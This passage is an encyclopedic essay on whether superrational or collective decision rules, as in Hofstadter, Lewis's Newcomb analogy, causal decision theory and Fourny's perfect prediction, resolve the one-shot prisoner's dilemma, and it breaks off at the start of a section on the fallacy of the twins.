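# Whether superrational or collective decision rules resolve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

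## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and what it would mean to resolve it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since 1950, economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers have used it as the simplest model of how people pursuing their own ends can reach a result that none of them wants.

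The textbook conclusion is that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Some philosophers and game theorists think the textbook player uses the wrong decision rule, or general principle for choosing an act in each situation, and that a better rule would lead both players to cooperate. Under one such rule, superrationality, each player assumes that equally rational players will choose alike. Under collective rules, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". Critics reply that choosing such a rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma, so the original problem remains.

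The name comes from a story. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences for firearms possession. Each robber cares far more about personal freedom than about the accomplice. Tanya is better off confessing whether or not Cinque does, and the same is true for him. So both confess, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. "Cooperating" here means staying silent, which helps the accomplice, not the prosecutor.

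### The payoffs

Game theorists reduce the story to a table. The two players, Row and Column, can each cooperate or defect. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the "temptation", goes to a player who defects alone (5). R, the "reward", goes to each player when both cooperate (3). P, the "punishment", goes to each player when both defect (1). S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a player who cooperates alone (0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma.

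One option *dominates* another if it gives a better result whatever the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, and Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. Most results in game theory require each player to know that the other is rational, to know that the other knows this, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this one requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

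A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation fails this condition because either player could defect and move from 3 to 5. The two outcomes in which only one player defects also fail it, because the cooperator could defect and move from 0 to 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

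Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3, to mutual defection, which gives each of them 1. This comparison doesn't require adding one player's gains to the other's or relying on an outside observer's judgment. Economists call an outcome Pareto inefficient when some other available outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the four in this table, and it is also the only equilibrium.

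In the standard payoffs, R is also larger than the average of T and S (3 against 2.5), which matters for anyone who argues that the players ought to cooperate. Without that condition, mutual cooperation might not be the best the two could do together. If T were 10 and each player privately rolled a die and cooperated two times in three, each could expect about 3.67 points, more than the 3 from cooperating for certain. With T at 5, no such scheme beats mutual cooperation.

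### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation. They doubted that the equilibria John Nash had recently defined were the natural "solutions" of games. In early 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a hundred rounds of a somewhat asymmetric prisoner's dilemma. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, one player cooperated 68 times and the other 78. Both cooperated on every move from 83 to 98. One of them defected on move 99, and both defected on the last move, when retaliation was no longer possible.

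Flood printed Nash's comments in a footnote to his report. Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people cannot show what would be rational in a single round. The objection was a good one, and the rest of the argument about one-shot play depends on distinguishing it from repeated play.

Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, made up the story of the two prisoners a little later to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005), who wrote to Tucker to sort out conflicting citations, dates Tucker's handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", including Hofstadter's (1983) *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy did too, but has since corrected the error. The phrase does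 not appear in the original handout, and its first known appearance in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

### What "one-shot" leaves out

In a one-shot game the players meet once, choose without seeing each other's choice, and collect their payoffs. They cannot learn about each other from earlier rounds or retaliate in later ones. *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma* (2017) points out that reputation schemes therefore cannot sustain cooperation in this game, because they need past behavior to track and a future in which the record counts.

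Binding contracts don't resolve the dilemma either, because they replace it with a different game. If a court fines anyone who defects three points, defecting alone yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting together yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperating is now the dominant choice, since it earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 0 rather than −2 against a defector. The same holds for most of the remedies that Conversable Economist's *the prisoners dilemma celebrating its 70th anniversary* (2020) collects, from the criminal's rule that "snitches get stitches" to verified arms treaties and taxes that pay for public goods. These remedies get people out of many real dilemmas, but they don't help two players who have none of them available.

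Repetition changes the problem because defecting now can lead the other player to defect later, so the payoffs of a single round no longer determine the best choice. When the players don't know which round will be the last, it can be an equilibrium for each to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. Mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium in the one-shot game.

The payoffs in the one-shot game are meant to cover everything a player cares about, including kindness and guilt, so concern for the other player can't be added as a further reason to cooperate. If the table above showed only prize money, a player might value the other's winnings as much as her own. To her the outcomes would be worth 6 if both cooperate, 5 if exactly one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperating would then be her better choice whatever the other player did, so she would not be in a prisoner's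 dilemma, even if someone who saw only the money thought she was. Generosity therefore explains a good deal of cooperation, but it doesn't show whether cooperation is rational in the game as defined.

### Choosing an act and choosing a rule

Once contracts, reputation and kindness are excluded, only the player's own reasoning remains, so the proposals for rescuing cooperation all focus on that reasoning. They depend on a distinction between acts and rules. An act is what a player does on this occasion, which is either cooperate or defect. A decision rule selects an act on every occasion, including this one. "Take the dominant option wherever there is one" and "do your part in whatever is best for the group" are both rules. Two rules can select the same act in nearly every situation and differ only in the prisoner's dilemma.

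The textbook player assesses an act by holding the other player's choice fixed and comparing two numbers in a column of the table. One can assess a rule by how its followers fare across all the partners they might meet, including partners who respond to the rule itself. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this second view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the dilemma as a problem of designing agents that do well against many others. The agents are in effect computer programs that can read one another. A program that always defects gets only 1 when it meets its own copy, and one that always cooperates gets 0 from any opponent able to recognize and exploit it. A sensible designer would therefore look for a program that cooperates only under certain conditions.

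Tanya, however, is making a single choice, not designing anything. Even if being the sort of person who cooperates would have served her well, and even if Cinque knew she was that sort, the table shows that she would still do better by defecting now. The encyclopedia raises this worry about intentions that others can see: why should anyone expect a player to carry one out when ignoring it would leave the player better off? An argument that a rule is good to have therefore doesn't yet justify the act that the rule selects. Someone who defends cooperation by appeal to rules has to show how the one justifies the other, or else explain why a rational person would judge only the rule.

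### The stag hunt

It is easy to slide from the prisoner's dilemma into a more hopeful game that looks very like it. Change one payoff in the standard table, raising R from 3 to 6, so that cooperating together now beats defecting alone:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects, so neither option dominates. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. There are two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first.

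A player in a stag hunt can still go wrong, but only for want of confidence in the other. Let *p* be the probability that the other cooperates. With R at 6, cooperating brings 6*p* on average and defecting brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperation is the better bet whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the cooperator's average is 3*p* while the defector's stays the same, and no value of *p* makes cooperation the better bet. Complete certainty that the other will cooperate only widens the gap. (Both sums assume that *p* is the same whichever option the player takes. Some defenders of cooperation deny exactly that.)

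The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ when the players move in turn. In the stag hunt, a second player who has seen the first cooperate prefers a payoff of 6 to one of 5, so he cooperates too. The first player foresees this, and both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player prefers 5 to 3 and defects even if the first has cooperated. The first player foresees this and defects as well. David Hume described this case two centuries before RAND, using two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help once his neighbour's crop is in, so he offers none, and both lose their harvests.

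The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore for the view that, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a true prisoner's dilemma, any "problem" of reaching it would be unsolvable. On that view, people who worry about cooperation should study the stag hunt, where cooperation is difficult but possible. They may be right about many real situations, but the argument depends on the assumption that rational players must end in an equilibrium, which defenders of other decision rules dispute.

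### Three tests for a resolution

Flood and Dresher hoped that somebody at RAND would "resolve" their game with a theory that reconciled individual and collective rationality, but nobody did. William Poundstone, in a 1992 history of the game that Conversable Economist quotes, reported that both men had come to think the game would never be resolved, and that almost all game theorists agreed. Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *The Parable of the Prisoners*, also calls the dilemma inescapable when the game is played once. *Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the original story of the prisoners already hinted at a solution.

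People mean different things by a solution, which is part of the difficulty. To count as a solution, a proposal should answer three questions satisfactorily.

1. *Does it recommend cooperation with the payoffs unchanged?* Fines, future rounds and affection for the other player all fail here, useful as they are. So does any argument that works only because cooperating together has quietly become better than defecting alone, since that is an argument about the stag hunt.

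2. *Does each individual have a reason to follow it?* Everyone in this debate already grants that 3 each is better than 1 each, so it proves little to show that a rule would be splendid if all adopted it. Row needs a reason for Row to adopt it, given what Row wants. Someone who believes that groups can reason as groups may object that this demand favours individualists from the start. Even so, a person who has not yet begun to think as a member of the group can fairly ask why she should.

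3. *Does it survive players who do not follow it?* Suppose a fraction *q* of the people one might meet always cooperate and the rest always defect. A cooperator averages 3*q* and a defector 1 + 4*q*. If nine people in ten cooperate, that is 2.7 against 4.6, and the cooperator does worse at every other value of *q* too. A follower who could tell the two kinds apart, and who cooperated only with the cooperators, would average 2.8 and never get less than 1. If everyone who cooperates were equally discriminating, a known defector would get 1 from each of them and lose the advantage. But all of this depends on being able to tell who is who, and Tanya and Cinque have a wall between them.

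## The case that defection is rational

Most economists and some philosophers accept the textbook conclusion that a rational player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. David Gauthier, a philosopher who rejects that conclusion, describes the division this way in *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality*. On the orthodox view, two rational players who get 1 each instead of 3 are in an unfortunate situation, but neither has made a mistake. The case for this view starts with the dominance argument, which has five premises:

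1. Column will either cooperate or defect.
2. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.
3. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. Column's choice is independent of Row's.
5. If one option gives a better result in every case, and the cases are independent of the choice, a rational player takes that option.

Row should therefore defect, and the same reasoning applies to Column.

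The first three premises only describe the table. Opponents mostly attack the premise about independence, and the argument fails without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. This is also a dominance argument, but it fails because studying makes him more likely to pass. For this reason, Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the cases in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

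"Independent" can mean two things here. Column's choice is causally independent of Row's if nothing Row does can affect it. It is probabilistically independent if knowing Row's choice would not help an observer predict Column's. The choices of Tanya and Cinque, the two prisoners in separate cells, are causally independent. But if they think alike, Tanya's confessing is some evidence that Cinque will confess too, so their choices may not be probabilistically independent. Defenders of defection hold that the dominance argument requires only causal independence, while many of their opponents hold that it requires both kinds.

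### Whether the payoffs settle the question

Some game theorists, of whom Ken Binmore is the best known, think there is nothing left to argue about once the payoff table is correct. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and asks why some scholars feel a need "to deny the obvious". He recalls that his mother used to scold him by asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His silent answer was that he was not everybody, and that his behavior would not change anyone else's.

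Binmore also argues from the meaning of payoffs. Suppose a game theorist is writing down the payoffs of a player called Adam, whose opponent is Eve. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve was going to cooperate, the theorist writes a larger number for defecting alone than for cooperating together. The theorist fills in the other two numbers by asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to defect. If Adam would defect in both cases, his choice doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve, so he will also defect when he doesn't know what she will do. On this account, the numbers record Adam's choices rather than explain them. Economists call this the revealed-preference interpretation, and it implies that anyone who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma, because the theorist must have written down the wrong numbers.

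Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees with Binmore that players should defect but rejects this reason. A player chooses between strategies, not outcomes, so the choice can't reveal how the player ranks all the outcomes. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy prefers acceptance to refusal, but he can't reveal this by choosing between them, because Elizabeth makes that choice. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, makes the same point about the dilemma, where each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates but can't reveal this preference through any choice.

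Binmore can reply that he means hypothetical choices, the ones Adam would make if he knew what Eve was doing. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe such choices, but points out that Adam doesn't face them in the game. If hypothetical choices could settle how Adam should play, one could equally ask him to choose between both players cooperating and both defecting, and he would pick mutual cooperation. Adam doesn't face that choice either, so Lehtinen doesn't conclude that he should cooperate, only that a theorist still needs a principle to get from Adam's preferences to his move.

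Two parts of Binmore's position survive this criticism. First, the payoffs must still cover everything the players care about, a requirement that Lehtinen calls reasonable and that doesn't depend on revealed preference. Second, a player with these payoffs who maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the possible payoffs) will defect. But Lehtinen's proof of this assumes the other player is equally likely to cooperate whichever option the first player chooses, so it also relies on the premise about independence.

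If payoffs are preferences, a player can cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen thinks a player who cooperates is irrational because the dominance principle is so compelling, but he presents this as a judgment about the principle, not as a matter of definition. Someone who proposes a different decision rule can therefore accept every payoff in the table and still dispute that judgment.

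### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have mostly argued about independence through another puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to the field. A being that predicts people's choices extremely well, with no known errors, sets out two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. It has already made its prediction, and the player knows all of this.

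| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates, since it yields $1,000 more in each column. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave richer. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the usual sums for a being that is right 99% of the time:

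- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These sums use a 99% probability of finding the million for a player who takes one box and a 1% probability for a player who takes both. Defenders of taking both boxes object that the million is either there or not, and the player's choice can't change that. If the million is there with probability *m*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *m* on average, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one.

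### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. He first changed the prisoners' payoffs to money. Each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. A prisoner gets $1,001,000 for taking the money while the other leaves it (T), $1,000,000 if both leave it (R), $1,000 if both take it (P), and nothing for leaving it while the other takes it (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S, and the four amounts are the same as those in Newcomb's table.

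The only remaining difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the dilemma. Lewis removed this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that the million depends on some process whose result *could* support one. One such process is a simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the player, puts it in the same situation and sees whether it takes the thousand. The replica may be a poor one. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament.

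Lewis calculated how reliable the replica must be for the puzzle to arise. One way of doing the sums favors leaving the thousand whenever the replica's average reliability is greater than (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Below that threshold, both ways favor taking the thousand. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the thousand is worth so little relative to the million. When it is worth relatively more, the two prisoners have to be more alike for the puzzle to arise.

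The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as critics of the claim that the puzzles are identical. Bermúdez objects that a player who is sure the other will make the same choice sees only two possible outcomes, while a prisoner's dilemma has four. This objection is strongest for perfect copies and weaker at the low reliabilities that Lewis allowed, where all four outcomes remain possible.

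If Lewis is right, people who would take only one box should cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and people who would take both should defect. Lewis would take both boxes, and he thought it rational to defect even if the two prisoners are certain to choose alike. His argument also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as science fiction, since he regarded prisoner's dilemmas as "deplorably common in real life".

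### Causal decision theory and the near-copy

The view behind Lewis's answer is *causal decision theory*, which tells people to choose the act with the best expected effects. In the version that Lewis published in 1981, a player lists the possible situations *K* that the act can't influence, including how results depend causally on the act. The expected utility of an act *A* is then:

U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × u(*A* and *K*)

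The player multiplies the value of doing *A* in each situation *K* by the probability of that situation, P(*K*), and adds up the results. Evidential decision theory, the main rival view, instead uses the probability of *K* given that the player does *A*.

Suppose Row plays the standard dilemma against a near-copy who will make the same choice 99 times in 100. Row can't influence the copy, which will either cooperate, with probability *q*, or defect. The expected values are the same as against a stranger, 3*q* for cooperating and 1 + 4*q* for defecting. The 99% may affect Row's estimate of *q*, but defecting is worth more at every value of *q*. If Row feels inclined to cooperate and so sets *q* at 0.99, cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting 4.96. If Row expects to defect and sets *q* at 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.03 and defecting 1.04.

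In some cases, almost everyone would ignore such strong evidence. Suppose a gene causes both migraines and a taste for licorice, and licorice itself is harmless. Eating licorice is then a sign of future migraines, but someone who likes it would be foolish to give it up to avoid them, because what she eats doesn't affect whether she has the gene. Defenders of causal decision theory say that Row's cooperation would likewise be good news, as a sign that the copy cooperates, but wouldn't cause the copy to cooperate.

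Leslie (1991) thought this reply fails for an exact double. He imagined a universe whose two halves match perfectly, so that if he throws a stone, his double in the other half throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, which he granted is not real causation but thought just as good for getting things done. A causal decision theorist can answer that whatever made the halves match had already settled both throws. The licorice case supports that answer, though less than it first appears to, because the double goes through every step of Row's reasoning about what to do, while the gene doesn't work by copying the person's reasoning about licorice.

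### Why defectors end up poorer

A simpler complaint is that causal decision theorists do badly, which needs explaining if their choices are rational. Pairs of near-copies who cooperate get 3 each, while pairs who defect get 1 each. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave with a million and people who take both leave with a thousand.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that people who take both boxes never had a million to choose. The opaque box was already empty, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The same defense works in the dilemma. A defector whose copy also defects could have had 1 or 0, and took 1. If a cooperator's copy also cooperates, the cooperator takes 3 when 5 was available. The cooperator ends up richer because both of the amounts available were larger.

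Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, supports this defense with a case in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor expected Fred to take only one box, so he sees a million dollars in it. He takes that box and leaves the other, which holds $1,000, for no reason. The predictor expected Erica to take both, so she sees an empty box beside the $1,000. Fred ends up far richer than Erica could have been, yet even people who favor taking one box in the original problem tend to agree that he made a mistake. So being richer doesn't always show that someone chose well.

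The best reply is that Fred and Erica had different evidence, so they faced different choices. But in Newcomb's original problem everyone has the same options, evidence and desires, and anyone can foresee who will end up poorer. Gallow calculates that with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 over many plays and people who take both average $101,000. A defender of taking both boxes can't blame bad luck for this difference, because it is predictable. The defender can still object that a fair comparison would give each policy the *same* series of boxes, in which case taking both always earns $1,000 more per play.

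Gallow shows that this standard of fairness can make every available choice irrational. Suppose a predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose, and is right 80% of the time. A player who always picks the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking white with the money in the same places. The reverse holds for a player who always picks white. This is a problem for causal decision theory in general, but it doesn't undermine the case for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does.

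Lewis conceded that his reply would not persuade his opponents. He had hoped both sides could agree that, on any theory of rationality, a good enough predictor can always make irrational people rich. But suppose a predictor promises a million to anyone who makes the choice that evidential decision theory condemns. Once a player believes the promise, making that choice becomes excellent news, so the theory no longer condemns it. Its followers therefore never have to expect the rational choice to leave them poorer, while causal decision theorists sometimes do. Lewis called the result a standoff. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise concludes that the complaint about riches doesn't settle the dispute.

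The complaint is harder to answer in the prisoner's dilemma than in Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist can blame the being that filled the boxes. Two near-copies who defect have no third party to blame. Row has poor options because Column defects, and Column defects because of the same reasoning Row uses. Row can fairly say that he didn't cause Column's choice and made the best of it. This defends his choice better than it defends the reasoning they share, which left both players with poor options.

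Causal decision theorists have an answer to this as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should first become the kind of person who takes one box, because that would cause the predictor to put the million there. They still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Similarly, someone about to be copied might do well to become a committed cooperator first, because the copy would inherit the commitment. Tanya has no such opportunity, because whatever makes her and Cinque alike is already in place, and nothing she resolves now can change what he does.

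## The superrational argument from symmetry

In the dominance argument, Tanya supposes that Cinque's choice stays fixed while hers changes. Defenders of the argument from symmetry reply that she can't sensibly suppose this about someone who is as rational as she is and faces the same payoffs. If both reason correctly, they will make the same choice. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each prisoner prefers mutual cooperation. The argument requires only that both prisoners reason well and know this about each other, not that they care about each other, have a contract or will meet again.

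### From Rapoport to Hofstadter

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to a 1966 book by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport rejected the view, common at RAND, that rational players defect. According to Public Books' *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, he thought it rational for each player to cooperate so that they could reach a good result together, and he took the rival analyses to represent communism and capitalism. The argument from symmetry differs from this appeal to the joint result because it gives each player a selfish reason to cooperate. Row should cooperate because a player just like Row will do whatever Row does. Rapoport didn't press this argument hard, and he later preferred Nigel Howard's theory of "metagames", in which players choose among ways of responding to each other's strategies.

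The philosopher Lawrence Davis took up the argument in 1977 and defended it again in 1985. As Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes it, Davis tried to show that reason prescribes cooperation under certain conditions. The best-known version is by a cognitive scientist, Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, who first published it in *Scientific American* in June 1983 and called the players it describes "superrational". In steps, it runs:

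1. Both players face the same problem, because the table looks the same from either side.
2. Both are fully rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.
3. Reason gives one answer to one problem.
4. Both players will therefore give the same answer.
5. The outcome will therefore be either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
6. Each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection.
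7. A rational player therefore cooperates.

Hofstadter supports the third and fourth steps with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13. If they do it correctly, both write 39, and nobody thinks one child's answer caused the other's. Hofstadter holds that a valid argument must likewise convince every rational thinker, because otherwise reasoning would be a matter of taste.

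Hofstadter thinks the second step only requires a player to notice that the situation is symmetric, so that whatever choice is rational for one player is rational for all. He defines superrational thinkers recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers, but he doesn't think anyone has to work through an endless chain of thoughts about thoughts.

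Hofstadter knew that many readers would hear "if I cooperate, everyone will" as a belief in voodoo. He answered that the sentence is true but misleadingly phrased, and that a better version is "if reasoning guides me to cooperate, it will guide everyone to cooperate". He thinks a player should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk. Suppose the envelopes held answers to a division problem, and she noticed at the last moment that she had written 49 instead of 39. She would correct her own answer and conclude that the other envelopes probably contain 39 too. She would be changing her opinion of what they contain, not the contents themselves, and Hofstadter thinks the same holds for a player who switches from defecting to cooperating.

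### The best common strategy

If both players are going to use the same strategy, finding the best one is a matter of calculation. The strategy can include chance. Let each player cooperate with probability *p*, using a private die, so that neither player's roll affects the other's. Both cooperate with probability *p*², both defect with probability (1 − *p*)², and each player ends up as the only cooperator, or the only defector, with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Each player's average payoff is then:

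V(*p*) = *p*²R + *p*(1 − *p*)(S + T) + (1 − *p*)²P

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both players cooperate with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises steadily from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1. The best common strategy is therefore to cooperate for certain rather than randomize.

If T is 10 and the other payoffs are unchanged, each player's average payoff becomes 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*². Its slope, 8 − 12*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the average peaks at about 3.67.

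| Chance that each player cooperates | Average payoff with T = 5 | Average payoff with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.56 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

In general, cooperating with certainty is the best common strategy exactly when R is at least the average of T and S, the condition mentioned in section 1. If R is 3 and S is 0, the condition holds when T is at most 6.

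Superrational players therefore do not always cooperate. With T at 10, both cooperate only four times in nine. Four times in nine one gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and one time in nine both defect. The fifth step of the argument also needs repair, since players who choose the same *strategy* can still perform different *acts*. The dice have to be private because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, players who could coordinate their randomizing would have more outcomes open to them. With T at 10, a shared coin that picked which player defects would give each of them an average of 5, but players in separate cells cannot share a coin.

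### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter also invented a game in which superrational players have to use chance. An oil trillionaire named Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, none of whom knows who the others are. Any of them may reply by telegram, at no cost. If exactly one person replies, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins.

Sending a telegram can't hurt a player. If nobody else sends one, the player wins the billion, and if somebody else does, the player wins nothing whether or not they send one. But nobody wins if all twenty reason like this and send telegrams, or if all twenty hold back. Identical players who can't choose at random will therefore always get nothing.

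Now suppose each player rolls a die and sends a telegram with probability *p*. A player wins if she sends one and the other nineteen don't, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. This is highest when *p* is 1/20, so each player should use a twenty-sided die. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then about 38%, and each player has just under a 2% chance of winning the billion.

Players have an obvious reason to ignore the die after rolling it. Nineteen times in twenty, the result means a player should not send, and she then cannot win unless she ignores it. Hofstadter answers that genuinely deciding to abide by a die means abiding by it, and that someone who would ignore a bad roll never made that decision. For players with weaker wills, he suggests a button that rolls the die and carries out the result automatically.

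This answer assumes more than symmetry. A player who has rolled badly can apply the superrational test again and ask which common choice would be best for someone in her position. If everyone with a bad roll gives up, her chance of winning is zero. If everyone with a bad roll rolls once more and sends a telegram with a one-in-twenty chance, her chance is about 0.7%. By the same test she should now roll a second time, and after another bad result, a third. If everyone keeps rerolling, everyone eventually sends a telegram and nobody wins. A superrational player can avoid this only by applying the test once, before the first roll, and keeping to the plan even when a different choice looks better. This requires her to judge the rule rather than the act, which critics of rule-based reasoning refuse to do.

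### Asymmetric games and perfect prediction

Hofstadter's argument requires a game that looks the same to every player, and few real conflicts do. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to asymmetric games, building on the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's ideas and on Fourny's earlier work with colleagues on games in which players take turns. The method eliminates outcomes in rounds until at most one remains. In each round, every player works out the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves among the remaining outcomes, and any outcome that gives a player less than their guaranteed payoff is removed. If one outcome remains at the end, Fourny calls it the perfectly transparent equilibrium.

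In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so the first round eliminates the two outcomes in which one player gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting guarantees 1, so the second round eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

One of Fourny's examples applies the method without symmetry. Row chooses a row, Column chooses a column, and each cell again lists Row's payoff first.

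| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives Row 5 and Column 6. Under Fourny's method, Row can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Three outcomes give both players at least that much, with Row's payoff first: 6 and 8, 8 and 5, and 5 and 6. Among these, Row can be sure of 6 by choosing Top, and Column can be sure of 8 by choosing Left. Only Top and Left remains, and both players get more than in the Nash equilibrium.

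Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Sometimes the method eliminates every outcome, leaving no equilibrium. It also requires that players not randomize and that no player be indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny shows that the result matches Hofstadter's on symmetric games, but only if players can't randomize. Fourny's method uses only the order of the payoffs, so its players cooperate with certainty whether T is 5 or 10, while Hofstadter's players would start randomizing once T passed 6.

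The method depends on two strong assumptions. In every possible course of events, not just the actual one, the players are rational and each correctly predicts what the others do. If Row had chosen differently, Column would have foreseen it and might have chosen differently too. Fourny illustrates this with a telepathic species from *Star Trek* whose members have no trouble with the prisoner's dilemma because they can read each other's minds.

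He adds that the players don't have to be such good predictors, as long as they believe they are. This is true when both players believe it, but a believer who meets an ordinary defector will cooperate and get 0.

### The fallacy of the twins

Fourny assumes that Column would have chosen differently if Row had. Hofstadter tries to derive something similar from the fact that rational players choose alike, and this derivation is the weakest part of the argument. Its first five steps could all be true without giving Row any reason to cooperate.

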